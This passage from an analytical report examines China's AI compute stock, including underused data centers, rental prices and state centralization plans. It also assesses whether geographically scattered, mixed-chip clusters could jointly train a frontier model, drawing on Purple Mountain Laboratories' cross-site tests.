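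Monitoring has gone further than scheduling. In September the ministry announced that it could carry out coordinated monitoring of compute nationwide. This may eventually matter more for a national project than the marketplace does, because a government needs to know where chips are before it can reassign them. But monitoring would do little to reveal smuggled chips in facilities that never register.

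The industry ministry has set a 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI compute. Reaching it from the September total would require growth of about 37 percent a year, compared with 146 percent in the preceding twelve months. The ministry may be aiming low, as it did in 2023. But if the target proves accurate, China's stock of AI compute will grow far more slowly than the compute used in frontier training runs.

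Most of this compute will also go to inference. Liu Wenqiang, of a government institute for the information industry, told a conference in Hunan that inference would make up 85 percent of AI compute, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026). That would leave all Chinese developers together with 1,470 EFLOPS for training in 2030, or about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The largest American data center already has roughly 1.2 million.

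### Did the capacity go west?

Irene and Nick write in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a ChinaTalk article, that much of the new capacity is on the outskirts of rich eastern cities. They use CAICT's data on where China's data centers were in 2025, in which Hebei, the province around Beijing, ranks first, followed by Guangdong and Jiangsu on the coast. Only two of the four remote hubs, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, are in the top ten. Langfang in Hebei, about an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 data centers, whose customers include Huawei and the online retailer JD.com.

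Their explanation is partly about cost. The NDRC justified the program by noting that electricity can account for 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. But chips and construction cost much more than operation, and a ChinaTalk estimate for a 400-megawatt site puts electricity at only about 5 percent of the total over three years. Halving the price of power would therefore save about 2.5 percent, which a company could easily lose through longer delays or a shortage of technicians.

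"Fake" goes too far, however. A ranking does not show how large the differences between provinces are, and half of the hubs lay around big cities from the start, so building outside Beijing follows the plan. Companies are also putting a good deal of AI compute in Inner Mongolia, including at Huawei's Horinger site and in Ulanqab. Still, the central government used planning, investment and incentives to influence where companies built, and many of them chose the sites that suited them anyway. Moving chips from one company to another would meet much stronger resistance, and incentives alone would probably not achieve it.

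### The 2 trillion yuan plan

The state may soon own much more of the network. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years. According to Interfax's summary of the report, *КНР за пять лет вложит $295 млрд в строительство национальной сети дата-центров*, state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites, and Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the AI chips and other technology. Most of the money would come from government debt and state investment funds. The planned total is about ten times what all investors had put into East Data, West Computing by August 2024.

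The 2 trillion yuan does not include spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The planners hoped to link the country's scattered data centers by 2028, but it was unclear how private centers would work with the rest. HK01's *彭博︰內地擬斥2萬億人民幣建數據中心 8成晶片用華為擠走Nvidia* reports that discussions were at an early stage and that the NDRC, the finance ministry and the two operators did not reply to Bloomberg's questions.

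Later announcements leave most of this unresolved. In its September plan, the industry ministry expects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by the end of 2030, a broader category that may or may not include the sites Bloomberg described. The ministry also wants greater efforts to adapt computing facilities to domestic chips, but the published summary gives no percentage. The clause in the October guidelines has no budget or deadline. The 2 trillion yuan is therefore best treated as a figure from a draft.

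State operators are expanding in any case. China Mobile says it has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers, about 40 times the capacity of the Horinger site, though signing contracts is far from having chips installed and running.

If the plan went ahead as Bloomberg described it, it would change who owns Chinese compute more than who uses it. DeepSeek could rent compute from China Mobile and still compete with China Mobile's other customers. But state ownership would make rationing easier, since officials could tell state-owned operators which customers to serve first.

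### Which levels do the programs reach?

East Data, West Computing falls below the first level of centralization. The state steers where companies build, but a company that builds in Guizhou keeps its machines and decides what runs on them. The 2023 action plan and the November 2026 roadmap both set shared scheduling as a goal. The supercomputing internet has probably reached the level of shared scheduling, because it offers machines from a common pool to outside users. The other platforms have the listings and the identifiers, but without figures on completed jobs it is hard to say how much scheduling they do.

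The announced programs do not ration compute, and the NDRC has said the market will play the decisive role in the network. The 2 trillion yuan plan could give officials the means to ration, but it is still a draft.

None of the programs comes close to concentrating China's AI compute in one developer. Suppose the country's largest developer already had 20 percent of that compute, and the government gave it everything on the computing internet service platform, which has 14 percent of the national total. The developer would then have about a third. To raise its share above half, Beijing would have to take chips that rival companies now use, or direct most new chips to it for several years.

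## Why do data centers stand underused while chips are scarce?

China is short of the compute that AI developers want but has a surplus of other kinds. Reuters described a glut of data centers backed by local governments, running at perhaps 20 to 30 percent of capacity, in a report carried by Malay Mail on July 25, 2025. That same year, Chinese companies smuggled in Nvidia chips and rented more of them in Malaysia. Both can happen at once because idle servers are often a poor substitute for the ones developers want. They may contain the wrong chips, sit at a site too small for the job, or need software the customer doesn't have.

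### What the utilization figures measure

Reuters got the 20 to 30 percent figure from four unnamed sources and did not say what they had measured. The procurement documents it reviewed are firmer evidence. They show that state investment in these centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. The state had invested another 12.4 billion by July 2025, most of it in Xinjiang in the far west. Reuters also counted 11 canceled projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months before its report.

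Irene and Nick describe a report in Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, about an AI computing center more than 20 kilometers outside a western city, where land was cheap and the weather cool. Less than half of its racks held servers, and those servers were less than 30 percent used. The center cost over 30 million yuan (about $4.4 million) a year to run. The newspaper counted nearly 150 AI computing centers operating in late 2024 and nearly 400 more planned or under construction.

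AIwire (2025) relays an MIT Technology Review article that cites Chinese media reports that up to 80 percent of newly built compute was unused. This may well be the same estimate stated differently, since 20 percent used leaves 80 percent unused, so it adds little to what Reuters found.

These percentages are not interchangeable. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, distinguished three measures at a conference in November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*.

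| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rack-up rate | Rack space with equipment in it | Whether anyone uses the equipment |
| Allocation rate | Installed chips assigned to a customer | Whether the customer keeps them busy |
| Effective utilization | Chip time spent on productive work | How far a busy chip runs below its peak speed |

Suppose a data center has filled 60 percent of its racks, customers have rented 90 percent of the installed chips, and they keep those chips busy 40 percent of the time. The owner could truthfully report utilization of 60 percent, 90 percent or 36 percent (0.9 × 0.4). A critic could multiply all three and get 22 percent, which is the work done as a share of what a full building could do. By that last method, the western center's figure is below 15 percent.

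An empty rack has no chips in it, so it isn't idle compute. It may even be a symptom of the chip shortage. Goldman Sachs found in July 2026 that customers were moving into new data-center space more slowly than expected, partly because both Chinese and imported chips were in short supply, according to UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*. Counting empty racks as unused computing power therefore treats some of the chip shortage as a surplus.

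Electricity use gives a rough check on utilization nationwide. China's computing centers consumed 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to UDN's *大陸算力網絡 平均增速39%*. That is an average of about 19 gigawatts, of which perhaps 14 went to the equipment rather than cooling and other overheads. The country had 13.73 million standard racks at year's end, which could draw 34 gigawatts at the usual Chinese convention of 2.5 kilowatts each. The equipment therefore drew around 40 percent of what the racks allow. Because idle servers also draw power, the share of capacity doing useful work was presumably lower. These figures cover every kind of data center, though, and most of the racks hold ordinary servers.

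### Why so many centers went up

Local officials had good reasons to build data centers whether or not anyone needed them, because a data center adds to a province's GDP and shows support for a national policy. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* describes provinces competing with subsidies, cheap rents, tax breaks and housing. Shaanxi, which the government had not chosen as a hub, built 22 large data centers and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one. Guizhou, often held up as the program's model province, has not made a profit on its data centers.

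The officials who approve a project have often left their posts by the time its debts fall due. Xi Jinping complained about this at a Party meeting and asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

Investors were speculating as well. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that builders assumed government agencies and state-owned firms would buy the capacity. Others planned to rent chips to companies that wanted to train their own models, but DeepSeek's efficient, openly published models undercut that business in early 2025. TechSpot quotes a project leader as saying that everyone was selling chips and hardly anyone was buying.

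Many of the chips were poor choices. On November 25, 2026, *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, criticized companies owned by local governments for buying low-end and mid-range AI chips as an "admission ticket" to the industry before they had found customers. Those chips became inadequate as models grew. If a data center fails, its owner still has to pay for maintenance and power connections and bear the hardware's loss in value, and the newspaper warned of financial risk.

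Some of the capacity wasn't built for AI. Irene and Nick cite a March 2026 report in Communications Weekly, an industry ministry newspaper, that some western hubs still mainly contain general-purpose servers, which suit websites and databases. These count toward a province's total computing power but are nearly useless for training a large model. The buildings can be unsuitable too. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, explain that China's data-center industry grew by serving many small tenants. AI servers need far more electricity per rack than those tenants did, which is why *Study Times* forecasts a surplus of low-power racks.

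Distance is the most familiar explanation. Many data centers in western China still miss the government's target of a 20-millisecond delay, according to Reuters, and eastern companies hesitate to send work there. The longer delay rules out some uses, such as streaming video games. But a chatbot takes much longer than 20 milliseconds to write an answer, so distance is probably a smaller obstacle for AI than for the real-time services the planners had in mind.

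Remote sites also have trouble finding staff. A 2021 industry survey found that 87.5 percent of data-center workers were in the north, east and south of the country. Skill matters more as clusters grow, because one failed link can stall a job that runs on thousands of chips. In UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%*, Wang Yue of CAICT points out that clusters with the same hardware produce quite different amounts of useful compute depending on how engineers divide the work, manage congestion and recover from faults.

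Some customers can't easily use otherwise suitable machines because their software was written for a different maker's chips. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, while Huawei's Ascend chips use a different system called CANN. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026) describes the cost of rewriting a model's code for another maker's chips as often enormous. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* suggests that a national service might have to let customers choose their hardware. Offering that choice would help fill the data centers with Nvidia chips but might do little for those with Huawei chips.

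Some machines would still sit idle even if every site had good chips and good staff. Zheng notes that customers use the machines during the same peak hours, leaving them idle at other times, and that providers offer no off-peak discount to spread the load.

### Has the glut lasted?

Demand has grown sharply since Reuters published its figures. Chinese AI models processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and 100 trillion at the end of 2025. By the end of March 2026 the figure exceeded 140 trillion, according to the National Data Administration. In July a spokesperson for the statistics bureau said it was several hundred trillion, Global Times reports. So token use at least doubled in about seven months, while China's official total of AI compute grew 37 percent in the first half of the year. Tokens are an imperfect measure, since a small model needs much less computation per token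 than a large one. Xie Rendong of Tencent's financial cloud business says demand is growing three times as fast as supply, though his business sells compute.

Rental prices are a better test, because the owner of an idle machine has a strong incentive to cut the rent. *A100 prices in the Yangtze River Delta catch up*, from the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), puts the average rent for a server with eight H100s in western China at 82,500 yuan a month on October 10, 2026, or about $2.10 per chip-hour. Short rentals had become hard to get. One customer in September offered 90,000 yuan a month per server for three months, 27 percent more than a similar customer had offered in July. Another offered 100,000 yuan and found no servers, according to SMM's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*.

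Regional price differences help to separate the causes of idleness. A server with Huawei's older 910B chips rented for 13,750 yuan a month in the west, 29 percent less than the 19,500 yuan charged around Beijing. For H100 servers, the gap between west and east was only about 6,000 yuan, or 7 percent, according to SMM's *Index consolidates throughout the week; H200 long-term contract breaks 100,000*. If distance or bad management were the main problem, western H100s should be heavily discounted too. Customers seem willing to use distant data centers to get good chips, and location seems to matter mostly for chips they don't much want.

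Customers were renting even the older Huawei chips. SMM tracked 32 servers with 910B2 chips in eastern China, about half of which were vacant over the summer. Customers rented 18 servers in August, and by late September few were left and the asking rent had risen from 11,500 to 14,000 yuan. The servers hold only 256 chips, too few to infer much about the country.

Other prices fell. Annual rents for the H800 were 9 percent lower in September than in August, and small lots of H20s became slightly cheaper in October. Xie estimates that the whole rental market is only 5 percent of China's compute supply, and much of SMM's information consists of asking prices.

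High H100 rents also don't show that export controls caused the shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that one-year H100 rents rose almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, to $2.35 per chip-hour, as demand from American developers surged. Rents in western China were close to that level in October. The contract terms differ, but these prices look more like part of a worldwide shortage than a purely Chinese one.

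Evidence on utilization in late 2026 is patchier. CAICT found that only seven provinces had rack-up rates above 75 percent, but those rates don't measure how busy the chips were. Everlyn and colleagues still report both high vacancy and a shortage of AI capacity. However, they call the belief that China's data centers are empty a lazy assumption, and estimate that ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of a national capacity of more than 24 gigawatts. *Study Times* reports that the leading internet companies are running their advanced chips at full load.

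*China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) likewise describes a shortage of advanced capacity alongside underused lower-tier machines. In Zheng's words, "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". The 20 to 30 percent figure is therefore out of date for China's AI chips in general, but it may still be about right for remote centers with weak chips.

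Beijing could bring back some of the data center glut. The new five-year plan treats data centers as a source of electricity demand, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) infers that the government wants more of them in the west to absorb surplus wind and solar power. Electricity for computing centers in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price around Beijing or Shanghai. But data centers located to use up spare electricity may again attract few customers.

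### Does the waste show weak control?

The overbuilding may be a sign that Beijing has little control over what local governments build. It wanted data centers to use at least 60 percent of their capacity, but many used 30 percent or less. It chose eight hubs, but provinces outside them built data centers anyway. Beijing also could not stop cities from buying unsuitable chips, so it might struggle to make Alibaba give up its good chips for a national project.

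This inference is weaker than it looks. The cities that built data centers were following Beijing's enthusiasm for AI too eagerly, not defying it, and a company that loses its chips would be in a very different position. Beijing also reacted once the waste became embarrassing. In 2025 the NDRC began a nationwide assessment, tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after March 20 and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. It also planned to require new projects to have a signed customer and meet a minimum rate of use. The 100-odd cancellations are weaker evidence of Beijing's response, since Reuters links them to local governments' own worries about returns.

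On the other reading, waste gives Beijing a reason to centralize. In 2025 the industry ministry was working with China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom on a state-run cloud service that would sell surplus computing power. Chen Yili, a deputy chief engineer at CAICT, told a conference that "everything will be handed over to our cloud", which would organize and schedule the work. His slides gave 2028 as the target for connecting the country's public computing power. CAICT's 2026 report justifies interconnection by citing incompatible chips, scattered supply and inefficient use. These arguments would apply even if China could import all the chips it wanted.

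Both readings can be true, because poor control over data center construction creates the waste that officials then cite to argue for control over scheduling. But a scheduling service would most easily get access to the machines that a frontier developer wants least. Local state companies own many of the idle centers and would probably welcome the customers. The best chips are already in use, mostly at private companies that have no reason to offer them through the service.

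### How much of 100 EFLOPS could train a frontier model?

Suppose China has 100 EFLOPS of AI compute on paper at 16-bit precision, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. The table shows three deductions from that total, with low, middle and high assumptions about how much remains after each.

| EFLOPS remaining | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| On paper | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Without old and weak chips (60%, 70% or 80% remains) | 60 | 70 | 80 |
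| Without sites of under 10,000 chips (20%, 40% or 60% remains) | 12 | 28 | 48 |
| Without committed inference (27%, 50% or 70% remains) | 3 | 14 | 34 |

The share of old and weak chips is a guess. Peak speed also overstates the practical performance of Chinese chips. According to the UDN article on Goldman's research, a server with Huawei's 910B or 910C chips produces only a sixth to a third as many tokens per day as one with H800s. Renting a 910B server around Beijing costs 27 percent as much as renting an H800 server there, which is consistent with that gap.

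The deduction for small sites has slightly more evidence behind it. China had 42 10,000-chip-class clusters at the end of 2025. If they averaged 15,000 chips of 0.7 petaflops each, they had 441 EFLOPS in total, or 28 percent of the official total. If all of those chips were modern, that would be 40 percent of modern capacity, the middle assumption.

Many other sites are tiny. Articles in the statistics bureau's newspaper, including 廉 (2026), describe city computing centers with 232 petaflops in Meishan and 400 in Taizhou. It would take about 430 centers like Meishan's to equal 100,000 H100s, even if the distance between them did not matter.

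The main text of CAICT's report attributes over 70 percent of current demand for compute to training. That is hard to reconcile with a footnote citing a forecast by the research firm IDC that inference would take 72.6 percent of China's AI compute in 2025. The low and high cases for inference roughly follow these two figures.

In the middle case, 14 percent of the nominal compute is usable. For the official total of 2,592 EFLOPS in September 2026, that is equivalent to about 360,000 H100s, with a range from roughly 80,000 to 870,000. Even the top of that range is less compute than the largest American data center has. The first two deductions probably already exclude most of the idle capacity that Reuters described, so filling those centers with customers would hardly change the result.

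The inference deduction differs from the others because the government could reverse it. Stopping all inference on the large clusters would double the middle figure to 28 EFLOPS, but companies would have to move their users to other machines or cut off service, and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has 345 million monthly users. The recovered chips would still be in separate clusters. At the assumed average size, each cluster is equivalent to about 10,500 H100s, so a training run that needed 100,000 H100s would have to span about ten clusters.

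## Could scattered data centers train one frontier model?

One training run can span several data centers. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models that way, according to its 2023 technical report. But Google owned every site, used its own chips throughout and had its own fast network. A Chinese run on 100,000 H100-equivalents might have to combine about ten clusters with different owners and different chips, some of them more than 1,000 kilometers apart. Whether that could work depends mostly on how much data the sites must exchange and how often.

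### How chips share a training run

In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual text, and calculate how every weight should change to reduce the error. The result, called the gradient, contains one number for each weight. The chips then adjust the weights and start on the next batch.

Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic within each layer among several chips. The chips have to combine their partial results before they can go on, usually twice per layer on the forward pass and twice on the backward pass. A model with 100 layers therefore needs about 400 exchanges for each portion of the batch. If the chips were 2,000 kilometers apart, light would take about 10 milliseconds for each exchange. The delays would add about 4 seconds per portion, and a training step can include dozens of portions.

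Pipeline parallelism works like an assembly line. Each group of chips holds a block of consecutive layers, runs one portion of the batch through them and passes the result to the next group. It can start on another portion while the result is being sent, so a short delay slows training only a little.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The groups communicate only at the end of each step, when they average their gradients to keep the copies identical, but this exchange involves a very large amount of data.

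Engineers at Purple Mountain Laboratories, a government-backed network research center in Nanjing, give rough requirements for each method in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (2025), a white paper on training across regions. Tensor parallelism needs responses within microseconds. Data parallelism needs hundreds of gigabits a second in a cluster of a thousand chips, while pipeline parallelism needs only tens. The engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside one server and data parallelism inside one data center, and send only pipeline traffic over long distances.

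### Two sites 2,000 kilometers apart

Suppose two distant sites each train a copy of a model with a trillion weights, and each number in the gradient takes two bytes. Each site adds up the gradients from its own chips and sends the total to the other. Each transfer is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and takes 40 seconds on a 400-gigabit-per-second link. The light's travel time of 10 milliseconds is negligible by comparison.

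If the chips calculate for 10 seconds at each step and then wait 40 seconds for the transfer, their efficiency is 20 percent. The two sites together would train the model more slowly than either could alone. The table shows how the result changes with a faster link, with overlap (sending some results while still calculating others) and with less frequent exchanges.

| Link speed (gigabits a second) | Transfer time | Efficiency, exchange every step | Same, with perfect overlap | Efficiency, exchange every 500 steps |
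|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 160 s | 6% | 6% | 97% |
| 400 | 40 s | 20% | 25% | 99% |
| 1,600 | 10 s | 50% | 100% | Over 99% |
| 4,000 | 4 s | 71% | 100% | Over 99% |

Perfect overlap between computation and communication is unrealistic, because the chips have no gradient to send until they begin working backward through the model. But a single optical fiber can carry tens of terabits a second, so a government could give two sites a link fast enough for ordinary training. Training across ten sites is harder. With the standard method, in which each site passes partial sums around a ring, each would have to send 3.6 terabytes per step. That takes 72 seconds at 400 gigabits a second and reduces efficiency to 12 percent.

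### Exchanging less often

The alternative is to let each site train alone for a while. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the best-known way of doing this in *DiLoCo* (2023), and later methods vary the same procedure:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, *θ*.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for, say, 500 steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from *θ*. The difference records how far, and in which direction, those 500 steps moved the model.
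4. The sites average their differences and treat the average, Δ, as if it were a gradient. They first update a running total of past movement, *v* ← *μv* + Δ, and then the shared weights, *θ* ← *θ* − *η*(Δ + *μv*). Here *η* sets the size of the update and *μ* sets how much earlier rounds count.
5. Every site replaces its copy with the new *θ*, and the next round begins.

In the two-site example, each 40-second transfer now follows 5,000 seconds of calculation, so communication takes 0.8 percent of the time. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges because each trains only on its own data, so averaging them does not produce the same model as ordinary training.

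Charles and colleagues measured how much this method raises the loss (a measure of prediction error) in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). With eight copies of a model, the loss was about 4 percent higher than in ordinary training at 35 million weights, but only about 1 percent higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies of the larger model, the difference practically disappeared. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, making up a 1 percent difference might take a fifth more compute.

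These are small models. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes one of the largest published runs of this kind, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using machines that contributors connected over the internet. The run required about 5 × 10²³ operations, which a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its peak speed could do in under four hours. Charles and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty may keep shrinking as models grow, but a government would take a considerable risk by relying on that for a frontier model.

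Low-communication training also suits a handful of large clusters better than hundreds of small ones. Each site needs enough memory for the whole model, plus its gradients and optimizer state. At a typical 16 bytes per weight, a trillion weights need 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s. Meishan's city computing center, with 232 petaflops, might have just enough memory, but it would complete only about 11 steps in the time a cluster equivalent to 10,500 H100s took to complete 500.

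### The 98 percent claim

In his *Qiushi* article of October 2026, Liu Yunjie wrote that Chinese tests of training across sites 2,000 kilometers apart had reached 98 percent of the efficiency of a single site. He presents this as a way around the foreign chip blockade. He argues that China cannot copy a Western approach that depends on the best chips, so it should link its dispersed machines and aim for "winning through strength in numbers" (Ginger River Review's translation). *数算融合网络技术发展研究* (2025), which Liu co-wrote, had already proposed large-scale cooperation between computing centers to get past the limits of single sites.

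Liu is chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories. His claim is probably based on a test in a white paper that the lab published fourteen months before his article, which gives a result of 97.95 percent for the test. The engineers trained an enlarged version of Mixtral, an openly published model, with 101 billion weights. They used 24 Nvidia H20s, first at one site and then split between Qingyang, in the northwest, and Hangzhou, near the east coast.

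| Test | Seconds per step | Efficiency compared with one site |
|---|---|---|
| One site, batch of 30 | 60.7 | 100% |
| Two sites | 68.4 | 89% |
| Two sites, with overlap | 64.4 | 94% |
| Two sites, with other traffic on the link | 171.1 | 35% |
| Same, with network control to protect the training traffic | 70.2 | 86% |
| Two sites, link limited to 0.4 gigabits a second | 185.3 | 33% |
| One site, batch of 128 | 210.4 | 100% |
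| Two sites, batch of 128 | 214.8 | 98% |

The experiment was tiny, since its 24 H20s have a lower combined peak speed than four H100s. Even in the 98 percent run, they would have needed more than three years to process a trillion tokens, and DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly 15 trillion. The baseline was the same 24 chips at one site, so the experiment measured how much performance the chips lose when they are far apart. It did not test whether scattered chips can match a large cluster.

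The engineers also split a single copy of the model between the two sites, with some layers at each, so the sites did not have to exchange gradients, which is what makes long-distance training difficult. Judging from Mixtral's published dimensions, the pipeline sent about 8 gigabytes per step in the runs with a batch of 30, while a full exchange of gradients would have sent about 200 gigabytes. Sending 8 gigabytes at 0.4 gigabits a second takes 160 seconds, roughly in line with the extra 125 seconds the engineers measured on the restricted link. They do not state the link's normal speed or whether the finished model was as good as one trained at a single site.

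The 98 percent efficiency also depended on a large batch, which reduces idle time by giving the pipeline more portions to work on. Each step processed 128 sequences of 16,384 tokens, or 2.1 million tokens. A cluster of 10,000 chips with the same layout would hold 417 copies of the model and process about 870 million tokens per step. DeepSeek used at most about 63 million per step for V3, and far larger batches tend to waste computation. So a big run would have fewer portions for each copy, and its efficiency might be closer to the 89 to 94 percent of the smaller batch. If a second site doubled a developer's compute, losing a tenth of the total to distance would still leave 80 percent more than one site provides.

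Liu has also described what may be another test. According to 环球网, he said that a model with about 100 billion weights needs more than 500,000 training steps, and that each step takes about 16 seconds on the lab's network. At that rate, 500,000 steps would take about 93 days. He said that without the network's protection, interfering traffic would add more than 20 seconds to each step and several months to the run. The 16-second figure must come from a different setup than the white paper's runs, which all took at least 54 seconds per step. Liu does not say how many chips it used.

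The network itself may be more impressive. China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) reports that the testbed moved data in 1.6 hours that would have taken 699 days over the ordinary internet. That roughly 10,000-fold speedup depends on a slow baseline. If the testbed ran at 100 gigabits a second, the ordinary connection ran at only about 10 megabits a second. State operators are pursuing the same goal. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* describes a field test by researchers from China Telecom and Huawei.

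In the white paper, Liu's colleagues at the lab say their system is meant for companies that want to adapt an existing model to their own data, using a few dozen chips for a few days, and not for training frontier models. They expect frontier developers to put everything in one room if they can, and otherwise to use at most three sites, preferably in one city, with the same owner and the same chips. This is much more modest than Liu's national supercomputer, and probably a more realistic guide to what the technology can do now.

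### Mixing chips

A national pool would contain H20s, H200s, several generations of Huawei's Ascend, and chips from smaller Chinese designers. Training one model on all of them has drawbacks even if they are in the same data center.

Engineers must first adapt their code to every type of chip in the pool and enable chips from different makers to exchange data directly. In *大模型时代我国高密度算力安全及发展研究* (2026), Wang Zhihong and colleagues list an incomplete software stack among five main obstacles to large-scale computing in China. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories count the engineering time they spend adapting models as one of the drawbacks of domestic chips.

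Numerical differences are harder to see. Different makes of chip round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they can get slightly different answers to the same calculation. These small errors can accumulate over a long training run, and if the loss suddenly jumps, engineers have more possible causes to investigate. Some chips also lack the faster 8-bit formats. If all the chips have to use 16 bits for consistency, those that support 8-bit arithmetic lose up to half their speed.

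Mixing chip types also leaves some chips idle. If one type finishes its share of a step in 6 seconds and another needs 10, the faster chips sit idle 40 percent of the time. Shifting some work from the slower chips to the faster ones would cut the step to 7.5 seconds. But engineers can't divide a model that precisely, because it has a fixed number of layers and each chip has limited memory.

Purple Mountain's engineers also mixed chips, adding four cards from the Chinese designer Iluvatar CoreX to their 24 H20s, and reported an efficiency of 95 percent. But each Iluvatar card holds two chips, and counting chips instead of cards lowers the figure to 84 percent. Training was 11 percent faster with 17 percent more cards, so the extra cards helped. However, the mixed run used overlap, which its baseline did not, and divided the model differently, so the test does not isolate the efficiency lost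 to mixing.

Larger tests are more encouraging. *H2* (Tang et al., 2025) reports training a model with 100 billion weights on more than 1,000 chips of several types, up to 16 percent faster than a baseline of separate groups of identical chips. Mixing chips can help if they complement one another. For example, the layers that need the most memory can run on the chips that have the most. But this result is about speed, and a frontier run would need many more chips to work together reliably for months.

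DiLoCo could avoid some of these problems. If each site used only one type of chip, different makes would have to work together only when the sites averaged their weights, and a slower site could do fewer steps per round. So a national project would do better to combine clusters that each use one type of chip than to mix chips within a cluster.

### One large site instead

A government could avoid most of these difficulties by putting new chips in one place. Huawei tries to compensate for its weaker chips by linking more of them closely. Its Atlas 950 system is designed to connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips in 160 cabinets, with shared memory addresses so that they behave more like one large computer. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, thinks it should suit large training runs that need a lot of communication between chips.

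The version that Huawei exhibited in Shanghai in July 2026 was an eighth of that size. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) reports that it had 1,024 chips and a speed of 1 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision. That is equivalent to about 500 H100s. The full system, due in the last quarter of 2026, would be equivalent to about 4,000, so matching 100,000 H100s would take about 25 of them. Engineers would then have to link those systems, though over distances of meters.

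Triolo expects the first users of the Atlas 950 to be Huawei's own model team, state-backed cloud companies, telecom operators and laboratories that need entirely Chinese technology. He thinks Moonshot and Alibaba would first move inference and smaller jobs to it, and move their main training runs only after it had proved reliable or Nvidia chips had become too hard to get. If he is right, the best domestic machines will not at first go to the best developers. Graylin says leading Chinese developers still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips abroad. But the start-up Zhipu has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, so it is possible to train a large model on Chinese hardware.

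Another Chinese system is already much larger. Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026) reports that the 100,000 cards at the supercomputing internet's core node in Zhengzhou form a single cluster, the Sugon 8000, in a machine room of only 2,000 square meters. ECNS's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) reports that the cluster's maker, Sugon, had 60,000 chips running there in April 2026, linked by a fast network it designed itself.

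Sugon says the machine can train large models, but the results it presented in October were scientific, from weather to crop breeding. By then, more than 20 applications had run on the full system, according to Global Times' *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (2026). This is reasonable evidence that the whole machine can work on one job. It is weaker evidence about frontier training, which keeps every chip busy for months, and the cards may be much slower than H100s. *云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践*, a paper on the construction of a Chinese cluster with 18,432 domestic chips, reports that the cluster could train models with hundreds of billions of weights, but leaves models with trillions of weights to future work.

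The largest plan is in Ulanqab, the Inner Mongolian city that Xi visited in October. The energy company Envision opened an AI data-center campus there in August 2026, and Global Times repeats a description of it as the world's largest single AI computing unit. That description is based on the planned total of 2 gigawatts, and Global Times does not state how much was working at the opening. At 2 gigawatts, with as much compute per megawatt as Huawei's Horinger site, the campus would have about 950,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of China's stock at the end of 2025. Filling it would take a large part of the country's new chips for some time, and would depend more on Huawei's production and on imports than on construction in Ulanqab.

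### Which machines could take part?

Only China's clusters of 10,000 or more modern chips are useful for a single large training run. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) likewise says that training a large foundation model requires a high-end cluster of that size, while centers with hundreds of petaflops can fine-tune models, run them for users or train small ones.

A national project would need fewer than ten clusters if it chose the largest. Adding two average large clusters to Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents would give it about 100,000. Purple Mountain's engineers expect a frontier developer to use at most three sites. Such a run looks feasible with a modest loss of efficiency if the sites have fast dedicated links and compatible chips. A run several times larger would need most of the roughly 360,000 H100-equivalents left in the middle estimate of China's usable compute, which are spread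 over dozens of clusters.

| Part of the stock | Most plausible use in a single project |
|---|---|
| The few largest clusters with modern chips | The main training run, on two or three linked sites |
| Other clusters of about 10,000 modern chips | Large experiments, or low-communication training if it works at this scale |
| Smaller groups of good Nvidia chips | Experiments, or moving the servers to a larger site |
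| City computing centers with hundreds of petaflops | Fine-tuning, small models and inference |
| Old and weak chips | Inference with small models |

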